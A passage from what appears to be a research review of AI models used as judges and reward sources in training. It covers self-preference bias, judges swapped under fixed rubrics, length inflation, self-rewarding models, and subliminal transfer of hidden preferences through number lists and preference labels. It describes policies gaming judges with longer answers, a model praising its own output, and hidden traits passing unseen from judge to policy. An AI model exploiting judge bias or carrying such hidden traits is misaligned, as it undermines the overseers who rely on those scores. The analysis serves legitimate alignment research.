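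Their other repair changed the rules instead of the judge. One copy of Gemma revised the text while another searched for cases where it was still ambiguous, and a penalty discouraged revisions that strayed from the original intent. On new exchanges, the two best versions each turned about a fifth from inconsistent to consistent and 4% from consistent to inconsistent. Both versions added rules stating which other rules take priority and when some don't apply. People can now read these priorities, whereas before each judge applied its own without stating them. But Gemma wrote them, so unless the developer checks them line by line, as Liao and colleagues recommend, the AI's contribution will only have moved from the verdicts into the text.

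### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also score an answer differently because of who wrote it. When a model often picks its own answers over another model's, it may be biased toward them, or it may be a strong model whose answers are better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing only answers of equal quality.

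Yang and colleagues had 20 models answer the same 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking both suggested cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, which is decent given that the researchers deliberately chose hard cases.

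Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs that included one of its own answers. It saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and its own answer won only if the model chose it both times. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues had the model judge equal pairs in which both answers came from other models, and counted how often a given answer won both times. The bias is the difference between the rate at which the model's own answers won and this baseline rate.

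| Judge | Chose its own answer both times | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. Models that judged well were often still biased. Thirteen models chose a clearly better answer over a worse one at least 80% of the time. Of those thirteen, six favoured their own answers, four favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

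Some of the other seven look suspicious. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking are strong reasoning models, yet they picked the better of two very unequal answers only 55% and 51% of the time. When they judged equal pairs written by other models, they also picked the same answer in both orders only about a fifth of the time, which is less than random guessing would give. Yang and colleagues class them as incompetent judges, but the test demanded a one-letter reply, and a model that normally reasons at length may simply handle that format badly. (The paper also breaks the results down by kind of task, but it gives one Qwen model's bias on text generation as 0.86 in one place and 0.336 in another, so the breakdown is hard to use.)

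The baseline can't remove all general preferences about style, though Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that prefers bullet points, and uses them more than other models do, will choose its own answers more often than the baseline predicts, even if it can't tell which answers are its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) supports this with evidence that the style of the answers and the data from a judge's post-training both affect how much it favours itself. The self-preference that Yang and colleagues measured is therefore partly a preference for the style in which the judge writes.

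If anything, that makes the result more relevant to training. When one policy writes every answer in a group, a bonus for authorship alone would go to all of them or none, so it wouldn't change how they compare. A preference for a style would still give higher scores to the answers most like the judge's own, and so could pull the policy towards the judge's way of writing.

Self-preference has a more direct effect when developers collect answers from several models and have one of those models label the pairs. LongCat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of equal pairs, so its answers would win at least that share of the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model fitted to those labels would have to score LongCat's answers about 1.05 points above equally good ones. If the reward model learned that difference as a feature of style, training at β = 2 would multiply the odds of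 an answer in that style by about eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would push away from its own style, so a developer who assumed that all judges prefer their own answers would correct its labels in the wrong direction.

Yang and colleagues reduced judges' bias toward their own answers by having the judge choose between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. The bias fell by 31.5% on average across the four models they tried, but by 69.9% in LongCat, so the others improved much less. Having the judge write out its reasoning before giving a single overall verdict didn't reliably help, and sometimes made the bias slightly worse. These results depend on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were used to decide which answers were equal in quality. If both undervalue some real merit in LongCat's answers, LongCat's apparent bias toward them is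 partly good judgment.

### Families, labels and shared mistakes

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine AI judges' ratings of more than 5,000 answers, using a statistical model to separate bias from real differences in quality. Some judges gave inflated scores to their own answers and to those of models from the same family. Yang and colleagues didn't separate these two biases, so part of the self-preference they report could be a preference for models from the judge's family.

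Published training work often uses a judge from the same model family as the policy, as with *MatrixReward*, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A judge that prefers its family's style would reward the policy for staying as it is. Shared mistakes could matter more. Suppose the judge and the policy both learned from the same sources that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy, when it isn't. The judge will find nothing wrong with an answer that repeats the error, and may mark down a correct one. This can happen even if the judge doesn't favor its own family, and a test for self-preference on answers of equal quality would miss it, especially when AI models with the same false belief decide which answers are equal.

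Judges also rate a text differently depending on who they are told wrote it. Researchers at the University of Zurich gave several language models the same texts and changed only the stated source. Agreement between the models dropped sharply, and in some cases disappeared. All of them gave a text lower agreement scores when told that a Chinese person had written it. This included DeepSeek's own model, whose scores fell by up to 75% on subjects such as Taiwan's sovereignty. Most models also gave slightly lower scores to arguments when told that another AI had written them.

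Because the text stayed the same, quality can't explain the change, so the Zurich experiment demonstrates judge bias more cleanly than most. But its setup is further from training, where a judge normally gets no information about the author and all the answers come from one policy. The effect would matter there if only some answers contained hints about who wrote them, which the experiment didn't test. It also didn't test whether a prompt that reveals the user's nationality affects which answers the judge prefers, another way the effect could enter training.

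### Does a judge's character change its scores?

Developers now train models to have a particular character, as Anthropic did with Claude 3, and then use some of those models as judges. In a November post, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had language models trained to have different characters score the same stories, and found that a judge's character shifted its scores.

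This supports the concern about Anthropic's loop, though it doesn't show that the loop passes the character on. A shift in scores affects training only if it is larger for some stories than for others.

Garg also tested whether judges favour stories by models like themselves. They did, but only slightly, both for models with the same character and for models from the same family. Judges were also no better at recognising the character of a story's author when the author came from their own family. This is reassuring about favouritism, and fits the wide spread that Yang and colleagues found, with as many models biased against themselves as in their own favour. However, taste matters more in fiction than in most of what people ask an assistant to do, so character may affect the scores more for stories than for a question about a tax form.

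Garg ran the test because of a worry about supervision. Models seem to predict their own behaviour better than other models can, so the best monitor for an AI system might be one built from the same base model, but that monitor could also share the system's values and blind spots. The lack of strong favouritism does little to settle this worry, because a judge that shares a blind spot with the policy will give a flawed answer the same score whoever wrote it, and so will look impartial.

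## Training one model under different judges

Those tests all examine only the judge's verdicts. To find out whether a judge's tendencies carry over to the trained model, researchers have to train the same starting model on verdicts from different sources, human or AI, and compare the resulting policies.

### People against an AI

Google researchers ran the best-known comparison in 2023, on models that are now long out of date. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) covered summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. For each task, the baseline was a very small version of Google's PaLM 2 that had learned from example answers but not yet from rewards. The researchers trained one copy against a reward model fitted to existing human labels, and another against a reward model fitted to labels from a much larger PaLM 2. The size of the reward model and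 the reinforcement-learning method were the same for both.

The AI labeller saw each pair of answers twice, in both orders, because language models, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer because of its position. The label was the average, across the two orders, of the probabilities it gave each answer. Human raters then compared the finished policies.

| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels | Baseline |
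|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: raters preferred it to the baseline | 73% | 71% | – |
| Helpful dialogue: raters preferred it to the baseline | 64% | 63% | – |
| Harmless dialogue: raters called the answer harmless | 76% | 88% | 64% |

When raters compared the two trained policies directly, the one trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, both of which are ties. Both policies wrote longer answers than the baseline, which may have raised their ratings, but they still beat it after the researchers corrected for length.

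A tie between two policies doesn't show that the AI's labels matched the people's, because policies can tie either by writing identical answers or by writing very different answers that raters like equally often. With the best prompt for each task, the AI chose the same answer as the human annotator in 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpful pairs and 72% of harmless pairs. On helpful dialogue, the policies tied even though their reward models had learned from labels that conflicted in nearly a third of cases.

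Some of that conflict is noise in the human judgments. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that people agree with one another on 73 to 77% of the summary pairs, so the AI's 78% agreement with people looks excellent. But the figures aren't quite comparable, because they measured the AI only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident, and those are presumably easier.

They also read summaries from both policies and noticed that the one trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as stating that a post's author was 20 when the post gave no age. The policy trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences, and several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" when the original posts had not asked that. Raters scored the two policies on 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which was which, and found no significant difference,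 but 70 examples are too few to detect a modest one. The two sources of labels may well have taught different faults that lost about the same number of votes, and the main experiment could not have detected that.

On harmless dialogue, the AI labels did better than the human labels by 12 points. This resembles Anthropic's result with Constitutional AI, and some of the same doubts apply. The human labels came from data Anthropic had already published, in which annotators picked the safer of two answers. Google's raters instead judged each answer on its own as harmless or harmful. These tasks differ because the safer of two answers may still be harmful. A refusal also counts as harmless, so a policy could raise its harmless rate by becoming less useful.

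In the Google study, Lee and colleagues also swapped AI judges, replacing the large labeller for summaries with one the same size as the policy. The small labeller agreed with people 63% of the time, down from 78% for the large one (random guessing would give 50%). Yet raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the large labeller, a difference that just misses statistical significance. Perhaps the small labeller's extra errors were mostly noise, which a reward model can average away over many labels. In a separate experiment, two policies differed only in how well their labels matched human ones, and the policy with the better-matched labels won significantly more often. Lee and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from two policies.

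### Scores straight from the judge

A reward model is trained on the starting policy's answers. As the policy trains, its answers look less like those, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues tried removing the reward model. In their method, direct RLAIF, the judge rates each of the policy's answers from 1 to 10 during training, and that rating is the reward.

The reward uses the judge's probabilities for all ten scores. If the judge puts 20% on a 6, 50% on a 7 and 30% on an 8, the average is 7.1, which becomes about 0.36 after rescaling to run from −1 to 1. Another answer that the judge would also score as a 7, but with more probability on an 8, gets a slightly higher reward. The policy can therefore learn from differences that would be lost in whole-number scores.

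Raters preferred the policy trained directly on the small judge's feedback to the baseline on 74% of summaries. With a reward model between the same judge and the policy, the share was 68%. Raters who compared the two policies' summaries preferred the directly trained policy's 60% of the time. So how the judge's feedback reached the policy mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Lee and colleagues suspect that the reward model copied the judge imperfectly and also became outdated as the policy changed. Imperfect copying would fit the finding that reward models keep some leanings of the language model they were built from.

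For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model. Raters preferred the trained policy to the starting policy 66% of the time. The formula for the trained policy shows how a model can improve from its own judgments. Suppose the model writes a vague answer 70% of the time and a specific one 30%, and as a judge scores them 0.2 and 0.6. At β = 3, training raises the specific answer to 59%. The model could already recognise the better answer but didn't write it often enough. People supplied the rating instructions and prompts, and the model made every judgment about which answers were good. The judge stayed frozen during training, so the standard did not change.

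A judge can also shape the reward by refusing to evaluate some material. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared direct scores with pairwise choices from several families of judge, using human preferences as the reference. It has no result for Meta's Llama 3 on the harmlessness task because the harmful material triggered the model's safety training and too many of its verdicts were invalid. If a developer had discarded the invalid verdicts and trained on the rest, Llama's refusals would have determined which topics the reward covered.

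### Five judges and one rubric

*Judging the Judges* comes closest to a full replacement test. In it, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, on medical and scientific questions with fixed rubrics, changing only the judge between runs. Each run used GRPO with eight answers per question and lasted 100 steps, or 6,400 scored answers, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

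They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with a rubric for each, and graded the answers with GPT-4o-mini. The length figures come from a sample of 1,000 of those conversations, where the test cut answers off at roughly 4,000 characters.

| Judge during training | HealthBench score | Average length (characters) | Answers at the length cap |
|---|---|---|---|
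| None (untrained) | 0.257 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.309 | not given | not given |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 3,869 | 42.9% |

The gap in score between training with the best judge and training with the worst is 0.043, about as large as the gap between training with the worst judge and not training. Alibaba's own fully trained version of the same model scores 0.307, and an hour of training on eight chips beat or fell short of that score depending on the judge.

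I would trust the ranking of the judges less than the spread between them. The researchers repeated the training five times per judge for the science test, but they calculated the intervals on the medical scores by resampling the test conversations, which leaves out chance differences between training runs. A side experiment, in which they varied how strictly they filtered out disputed answers, suggests that those differences are large. The score was 0.314 with no answers dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. The researchers concluded that 5% works best. But it's hard to see why dropping 2% would lower the score so much when dropping 5% raises it, and the 0.057 difference between those two settings is bigger than the whole gap between judges.

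The science results are weaker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 34.5% to 40.6% depending on the judge. Answers are graded against a key, so the judges' preferences can't affect the grading. But these figures come from half of the questions, and the order of the options mattered. When the researchers tested one policy per judge on all 198 questions, with the options shuffled ten different ways, the range shrank to between 36.1% and 38.4%, and the untrained model got 37.0%. DeepSeek's policy, which had been the worst of the five, was now in the middle. The choice of judge may have had no real effect on the model's science ability, which wouldn't be surprising after 100 steps.

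The effect on length is much harder to dismiss. All five judges used the same criteria, none of which was a request for long answers. Nearly every answer reached the length cap under GPT-OSS-120B, compared with about one in six under Gemini. Part of the growth may be legitimate, since answers that cover more of a rubric's points are usually longer. But the judges clearly differed in how much length they rewarded, and the policies differed accordingly.

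The limit on response length also changes which judge looks best. The policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.322 with a limit of 8,192 tokens. When its responses were cut off at 1,024 tokens, it scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266 on the same sample, presumably because the cutoff removed much of the content needed to satisfy the rubric.

The researchers tried to fix this by subtracting a length penalty from the reward, but only under GPT-4o-mini. The share of answers at the cap fell from 42.9% to 0.2%, and the score on the sample rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. Updating only a small set of added weights, instead of the whole model, also kept answers short. Nobody has shown that the penalty would work with the judge that had the 97% figure. Still, the penalty is a good example of people taking back part of the objective, because they had a definite view about length and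 could write it as a rule that needs no judge.

### When the grader is also a judge

GPT-4o-mini graded the medical answers and was also one of the five training judges, and the policy trained under it scored highest. If that policy had learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini in particular rates highly, this would raise its score. The researchers therefore had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, regrade the saved answers. They also included a policy trained under GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family as GPT-4o-mini.

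With the new grader, the policies trained under the two GPT judges lost the most points out of 100, 5.1 for GPT-4o and 3.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The policies trained under Gemini and DeepSeek lost 1.2 and 0.7. The GPT-4o policy had been almost four points ahead of the Gemini policy with the GPT grader, but the two were now level.

The researchers were reassured that the rankings stayed broadly similar and that their own method stayed on top. The uneven drop in scores is more relevant to authorship than the ranking. The answers didn't change between the two gradings, so a GPT grader favored something in the GPT-trained policies' answers more than an outside grader did. The simplest explanation is that the policies had learned from their judges a preference common to GPT models. This is about the most direct evidence from any of the five-judge runs that a judge's contribution persists in the trained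 model. However, the comparison involves only two graders, and GLM-5.3-Flash has preferences of its own.

*Autorubric* shows a milder version of the same thing. After training with Gemini as the judge, the number of test answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81 when Gemini graded them, and from 25 to 26 when GPT-5.4-mini graded fresh answers.

### What the judges disagreed about

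The researchers looked through training answers that two judges had scored very differently. One question was whether a doctor may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric called for a clear statement that nobody should, but the policy's answer was that overriding the refusal could be justified. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4o-mini gave the answer 4.99 and a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. Another answer correctly named the hormone motilin but left out a term that the rubric called for in the explanation. The judges gave it 4.00 and 2.63.

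Since the criteria were explicit in both cases, the researchers attribute the gap to strictness, not to ambiguity in the rubric. That seems right for the bone marrow question, where GPT-4o-mini simply got it wrong. The motilin case is less clear. The rubric's writers had marked both items as essential, but under the study's prompt the judge sees a list of criteria without weights or labels and gives one overall mark. The judge therefore has to decide how much to deduct for a missing term. It would not have had to if it had given a verdict on each criterion and a program had added up the weights.

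In four further runs, the two judges' scores were far enough apart to count as a serious disagreement on about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher score in 99.6% of those cases. GRPO would not cancel the gap, because it appeared on only some answers. In the examples, the answers with a gap missed something the rubric required, so a policy trained by GPT-4o-mini alone would be under less pressure to meet those requirements.

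Training under different judges also improved different skills. Of three judges compared by theme, DeepSeek produced the largest gains in communication, emergency referrals, asking for missing context and global health, while GPT-4o-mini produced the largest in complex answers, data tasks and expressing uncertainty. The two policies' total scores were almost identical, at 0.338 and 0.339, as in the Google tie, but here the theme scores show how the policies differed.

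On 132 conversations about genuine emergencies, the policies trained under the five judges all scored 1 to 6 points lower than the untrained model. This is one of the more worrying results, and comparing the judges only with each other would miss it. All five judges may undervalue something a good emergency answer needs, such as brevity. The rubrics or training questions could equally be at fault, because all five runs shared them.

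### Combining two judges

Simply averaging two judges' marks didn't cancel the errors specific to each judge. The policy trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's marks scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 scored by the policies trained under each judge alone.

The researchers got better results by filtering out answers on which the judges disagreed. If the judges' marks for an answer were more than 30% of the scale apart (1.2 points on a five-point scale), the researchers replaced its reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in the group. This made its relative score zero, so the policy learned nothing from it. With this filter, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair reached 0.347, slightly better than the best single judge.

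The best result came from adding a measure of each judge's confidence. A judge that puts all its probability on one mark gets a weight of 1, and the weight falls as its probabilities spread out:

$$c = \frac{1}{1+\text{variance of the judge's mark}}$$

If one judge is certain of a 4 and the other is split evenly between a 2 and a 4, the second has an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The combined mark is 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a plain average. Combining DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini this way, with the filter, produced a score of 0.364. The combination stayed first under the outside grader, at 0.355, and using both judges cost $4.46 for the run.

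The filter does not reliably solve the problem on its own. The model trained with the same two judges and the filter, but with ordinary whole-number marks, scored 0.295, worse than with either judge alone. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and DeepSeek only flagged disagreements, the score was 0.342, barely above the 0.339 without a filter. On GPQA Diamond, the combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that is not statistically significant.

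Leaving out disputed answers makes the reward depend less on which judge the developer picked, but the judge in the minority may be right. The filter would have dropped the bone marrow answer, so the policy would have learned nothing from DeepSeek's correct objection. The researchers warn that the filter could remove exactly the answers where one judge detects a safety problem. It also doesn't remove a bias that both judges share.

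### When the choice of judge matters less

*QUBRIC* (2026) found that changing the judge had a smaller effect. It also held the rubrics, questions and starting policy constant, and compared three judges: a model with 32 billion parameters, one with 235 billion, and a leading commercial model. All three produced policies of comparable quality, well above the starting point. The paper argues that a judge needs to apply the rubric reliably and tell good answers from bad ones, and that general ability beyond this adds little.

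The two studies may not conflict. *QUBRIC* designed questions and rubrics together and filtered them for how much a policy could learn from them, so its rubrics probably left a judge less to decide. It also used a single Claude model to grade quality, and the Google study shows how much can differ even when averages are equal. A developer could reasonably conclude from *QUBRIC* that a cheap judge is good enough, but not that the judges contributed the same things.

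The format of the verdict can also affect how much a weak judge harms the policy. When the Berkeley researchers had judges pick the better of two answers, the policy trained under Gemini scored 0.172 on the 1,000-conversation sample, far below the untrained model, while those trained under GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek scored 0.312 and 0.306. When the same judges marked each answer from 1 to 10 instead, all three policies scored between 0.296 and 0.317.

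A good record as a judge doesn't guarantee good training either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter policies under judges of the same size. It compared specially trained judges with off-the-shelf ones, both when the judge gave only its answer and when it reasoned first. The specially trained judges led to better policies at their peak, by 961 to 476 Elo points in the answer-only version. But the policy under the trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy under the off-the-shelf reasoning judge was ahead at 542.

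The same paper saved copies of a judge at several stages of the judge's training and used each copy to train a policy. The copy that judges stored answers most accurately does not necessarily train the best policy, which supports the view that a test of whether one judge can replace another has to include training a policy.

### The learner as its own judge

In Google's same-checkpoint experiment, a frozen copy of the model judged the copy being trained. Researchers have since updated the judge too. In 2024, a team at Meta and New York University had a Llama 2 model score its own answers using a fixed prompt, trained it on the highest- and lowest-scored answers, and repeated the cycle with the updated model as the judge. They called the result a self-rewarding language model.

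A model that rewards itself can reinforce its own mistakes. According to *Co-RL* (Li, 2026), its existing biases get stronger, its answers become more alike, and eventually training collapses. *Co-RL* instead trains several models at once, which share no parameters and reward one another. Using models of different families and sizes reduced the errors they had in common. Without any answer key, the method raised scores by 3.0 to 8.6% on average across seven text benchmarks. These benchmarks test reasoning, where an answer can be wrong even if all the models agree on it. Questions of taste or values may have no correct answer for the other models to steer a model towards.

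The most extreme version gives the model no criteria. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a very small chat model, on 2,400 prompts. Most were about the model itself, including AI risk, its welfare and its inner life, and some were moral dilemmas. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. After each answer, a follow-up message asked the model what reward it wanted to give, from 0 to 9, and that number became the answer's reward. In half of the runs, the message also told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. The rating reply was rewarded only for containing a valid number, so training did not directly push the ratings up.

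Zhong ran this 60 times, 30 with each message. Every run began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Only the message and the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, differed. The resulting models were still very different. Some claimed human-like feelings, some were blissful and professed love for the universe, one kind sounded like a Party loyalist, and others wrote hyphenated word salad. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, its versions called themselves anything from Llama 3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

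Chance probably has such a large effect because the ratings start out nearly uniform. When asked to grade its answers before training, the model gave a single number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those were 9s. Suppose 15 answers in a group get an 8 and one gets a 9. Under the standard GRPO calculation, the 9 has a relative score of 3.9 and the 8s have −0.26. Training then makes whatever set that answer apart, perhaps a remark about the universe, more likely. The same weights also produce the ratings, so the model may come to rate such remarks more highly too, and no outside signal corrects it. In one run the model learned to praise its own work in the answer, announcing a complete draft worth "a full Band 10/10".

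Zhong calls this mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices. He also found that many of the trained models answered "Yes" to almost any question, which confounds their apparent claims of consciousness. A "yes" to whether they were suffering therefore meant little, and he separately reports results without those models. The prompts also matter, because a model trained on questions about itself has much more room to change how it describes itself than one trained on tax forms.

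Even so, the experiment complicates the idea of a judge as an author. One model had as much control over the reward as possible, but its dispositions did not determine the outcome, since runs that started with the same judge produced 60 different models. With criteria this loose, a researcher who trained one policy under each of two judges would almost certainly find a dramatic difference between the policies, and it might have nothing to do with the judges.

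### Values and politics

Lee and colleagues warned that an AI labeller's biases could pass into a trained policy and grow stronger, and advised using human experts for labels in fields such as medicine, law and employment. But they measured preference and harmlessness, and the Berkeley researchers measured medical and scientific quality. No published experiment seems to have changed the AI judge while keeping the text fixed, then measured the trained model's values or politics.

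Some studies come close to training one model under different judges. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varies the order of three training stages (imitating examples, learning from preference pairs, and GRPO). *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) varies the reward and measures the models' politics. It builds a reward with separate weights for different qualities, then raises the reward for conservative arguments and lowers it for liberal ones by the same amount. A setting controls the size of this shift, and at 1 the gap between the two kinds of argument widens by one standard deviation of the original reward. The study uses the altered reward to choose which answers to train on and keeps the prompts, candidate answers and training procedure the same. All three models moved to the right as the setting rose.

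This is good evidence that a political lean in the reward reaches the trained model, at least when the lean is strong and consistent. It doesn't show whether real judges differ enough for swapping them to matter. The people who chose the weights put the lean there on purpose, whereas a judge working from a rubric about clarity or depth might favour one side only slightly, or only on a few topics.

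*PoliticsBench* (2026) gives some reason to expect small differences. It used three judges that had themselves been placed at different points on the political spectrum: Grok 4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1-mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the centre. The three agreed closely when scoring how far other models' answers leaned left or right. But judges that agree on whether an argument is conservative could still disagree on whether it is a good answer.

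All three judges' scores also shifted in the same direction on a control question. On average, they gave a plainly left-leaning answer 50, a plainly right-leaning one −62, and one written to be balanced 15.5, which is somewhat to the left. Either that answer wasn't quite balanced or the judges share an off-centre idea of neutrality. In the second case, a reward for neutral answers would be skewed in the same direction whichever of the three judges was used.

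## Experiments that give a judge a hidden preference

Two judges usually differ in many ways, so when policies trained on their scores turn out differently, it is hard to tell which traits each policy picked up from its judge. Some researchers have given a judge one known preference, such as for a particular animal, and had it score material that never mentions animals. If the policy trained on those scores comes to favor that animal, and a comparison policy trained with another judge doesn't, the scores must have carried the preference.

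### Preferences in lists of numbers

The method grew out of work on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers give a "teacher" model a standing instruction that it loves owls, ask it to continue a list of numbers such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the owl instruction, to imitate the remaining lists. Afterwards the student often names the owl as its favourite animal, and owls turn up in its answers to everyday questions.

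Cloud's team found this reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. With Qwen2.5 7B, the open model Cloud's team tested, it worked for only four animals, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). LoRA saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. They concluded that LoRA produced the effect.

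Feng and colleagues have the stronger case in this dispute. They reproduced the pattern, then showed that it came from using one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every size of add-on. When they tuned the rate for each size, the smallest add-ons transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher told to love cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, against 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. With 500,000 lists, the second student also acquired a strong preference. However, these figures are closer to a maximum than an average, because Feng and colleagues report each set-up at the learning rate that transferred the preference most.

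The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Instructing the teacher to love owls changes the probabilities it gives to many tokens, including numbers. A student with the same starting weights can match the altered number probabilities most easily by making a similar internal change, which also affects what it writes about animals. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes this change as a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity that has much the same effect as the instruction. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the mathematical version of the argument, from Cloud's team, covers only a single step of training.

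Students pick up a teacher's preference much more often when the two models share a starting point, but they sometimes do so without one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used Pythia, a family of small research models with several versions that differ only in their random starting weights or the order of their pretraining data. A run passed if the student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs passed, and the typical rise in the animal's probability among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and data order both differed, 19% passed, and the typical rise was under one point.

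Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that matched how often the teacher tended to use each number. The random lists kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo, another family of open models. Much of the transfer in Pythia therefore came from the teacher's preference for certain numbers.

### Less and less from the teacher

In all these experiments, the student copies text that the teacher wrote. A list of ten three-digit numbers can carry about 100 bits, and a student may see tens of thousands of such lists. In RLAIF, the policy doesn't imitate anything the judge writes, and the judge's label on a pair of answers carries one bit. It therefore seemed likely that an irrelevant trait could not pass from the judge to the policy.

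In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only token probabilities. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a version in which the teacher scores only the tokens the student chose. Tang and colleagues instead trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Their students wrote continuations of ordinary documents and still took on the teacher's favourite animal.

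Part of that transfer came directly through the probabilities of animal names. Even in a passage about something else, a teacher trained to favour bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability, and the student learns to do the same. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation cut the transfer sharply, though some remained when the teacher and student were the same model. A judge that returns one number for a whole answer gives the policy much less information than these token probabilities do.

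### A judge that only chooses between lists

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge can pass a hidden preference to a policy through its choices alone. They used two copies of Qwen2.5 7B. The policy was a neutral copy that wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The judge was told that it loved cats, lions or pandas, and it never wrote anything the policy saw.

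The judge did not give verdicts in words. For each list, the researchers calculated how probable it was that the judge would have written that list itself, with the animal instruction and with a neutral one. The preference score is the difference between the logarithms:

$$\Delta s = \log P(\text{list} \mid \text{animal instruction}) - \log P(\text{list} \mid \text{neutral instruction})$$

Suppose one list has log-probabilities of −41.2 with the animal instruction and −42.0 without it, and another has −39.5 and −39.1. The score measures only how much the instruction changes a list's log-probability, so the first list wins with 0.8 to the second's −0.4, even though the second is more probable both with and without the instruction.

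The highest-scoring of the five lists became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. Magistrali and colleagues trained a "normal" model on these labels and a "swapped" model with the labels reversed. For a control model, they gave the judge the neutral instruction both times. The difference is then always zero, so they ranked the control's lists by plain probability. The control labels therefore favour lists that are typical for the judge and are not random. Comparing the normal and swapped models avoids that complication.

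The experiment used two training methods, simple imitation of the winning lists and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. Each model then chose its favourite of five animals in response to 50 wordings of the question. The table shows the change in preference for the judge's animal relative to the control, apparently in percentage points. The teacher column gives the result of Cloud's original method, in which the model that loves the animal writes the lists.

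| Judge's animal | Teacher writes the lists | Imitation, normal | Imitation, swapped | DPO, normal | DPO, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +6.52 | +0.90 | −0.32 | +5.47 | −7.87 |
| Lion | +1.40 | +1.98 | −0.28 | +9.51 | −3.73 |
| Panda | +4.64 | +1.04 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −1.07 |

Every normal model moved towards the judge's animal and every swapped model moved away from it, which is the best evidence in the study. The shifts varied much more in size. Under DPO, the judge's choices moved the lion preference almost seven times as far as a teacher's own lists did, but they hardly moved the panda preference. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that a judge with a stronger initial liking for an animal gives a cleaner signal, but they did not test this.

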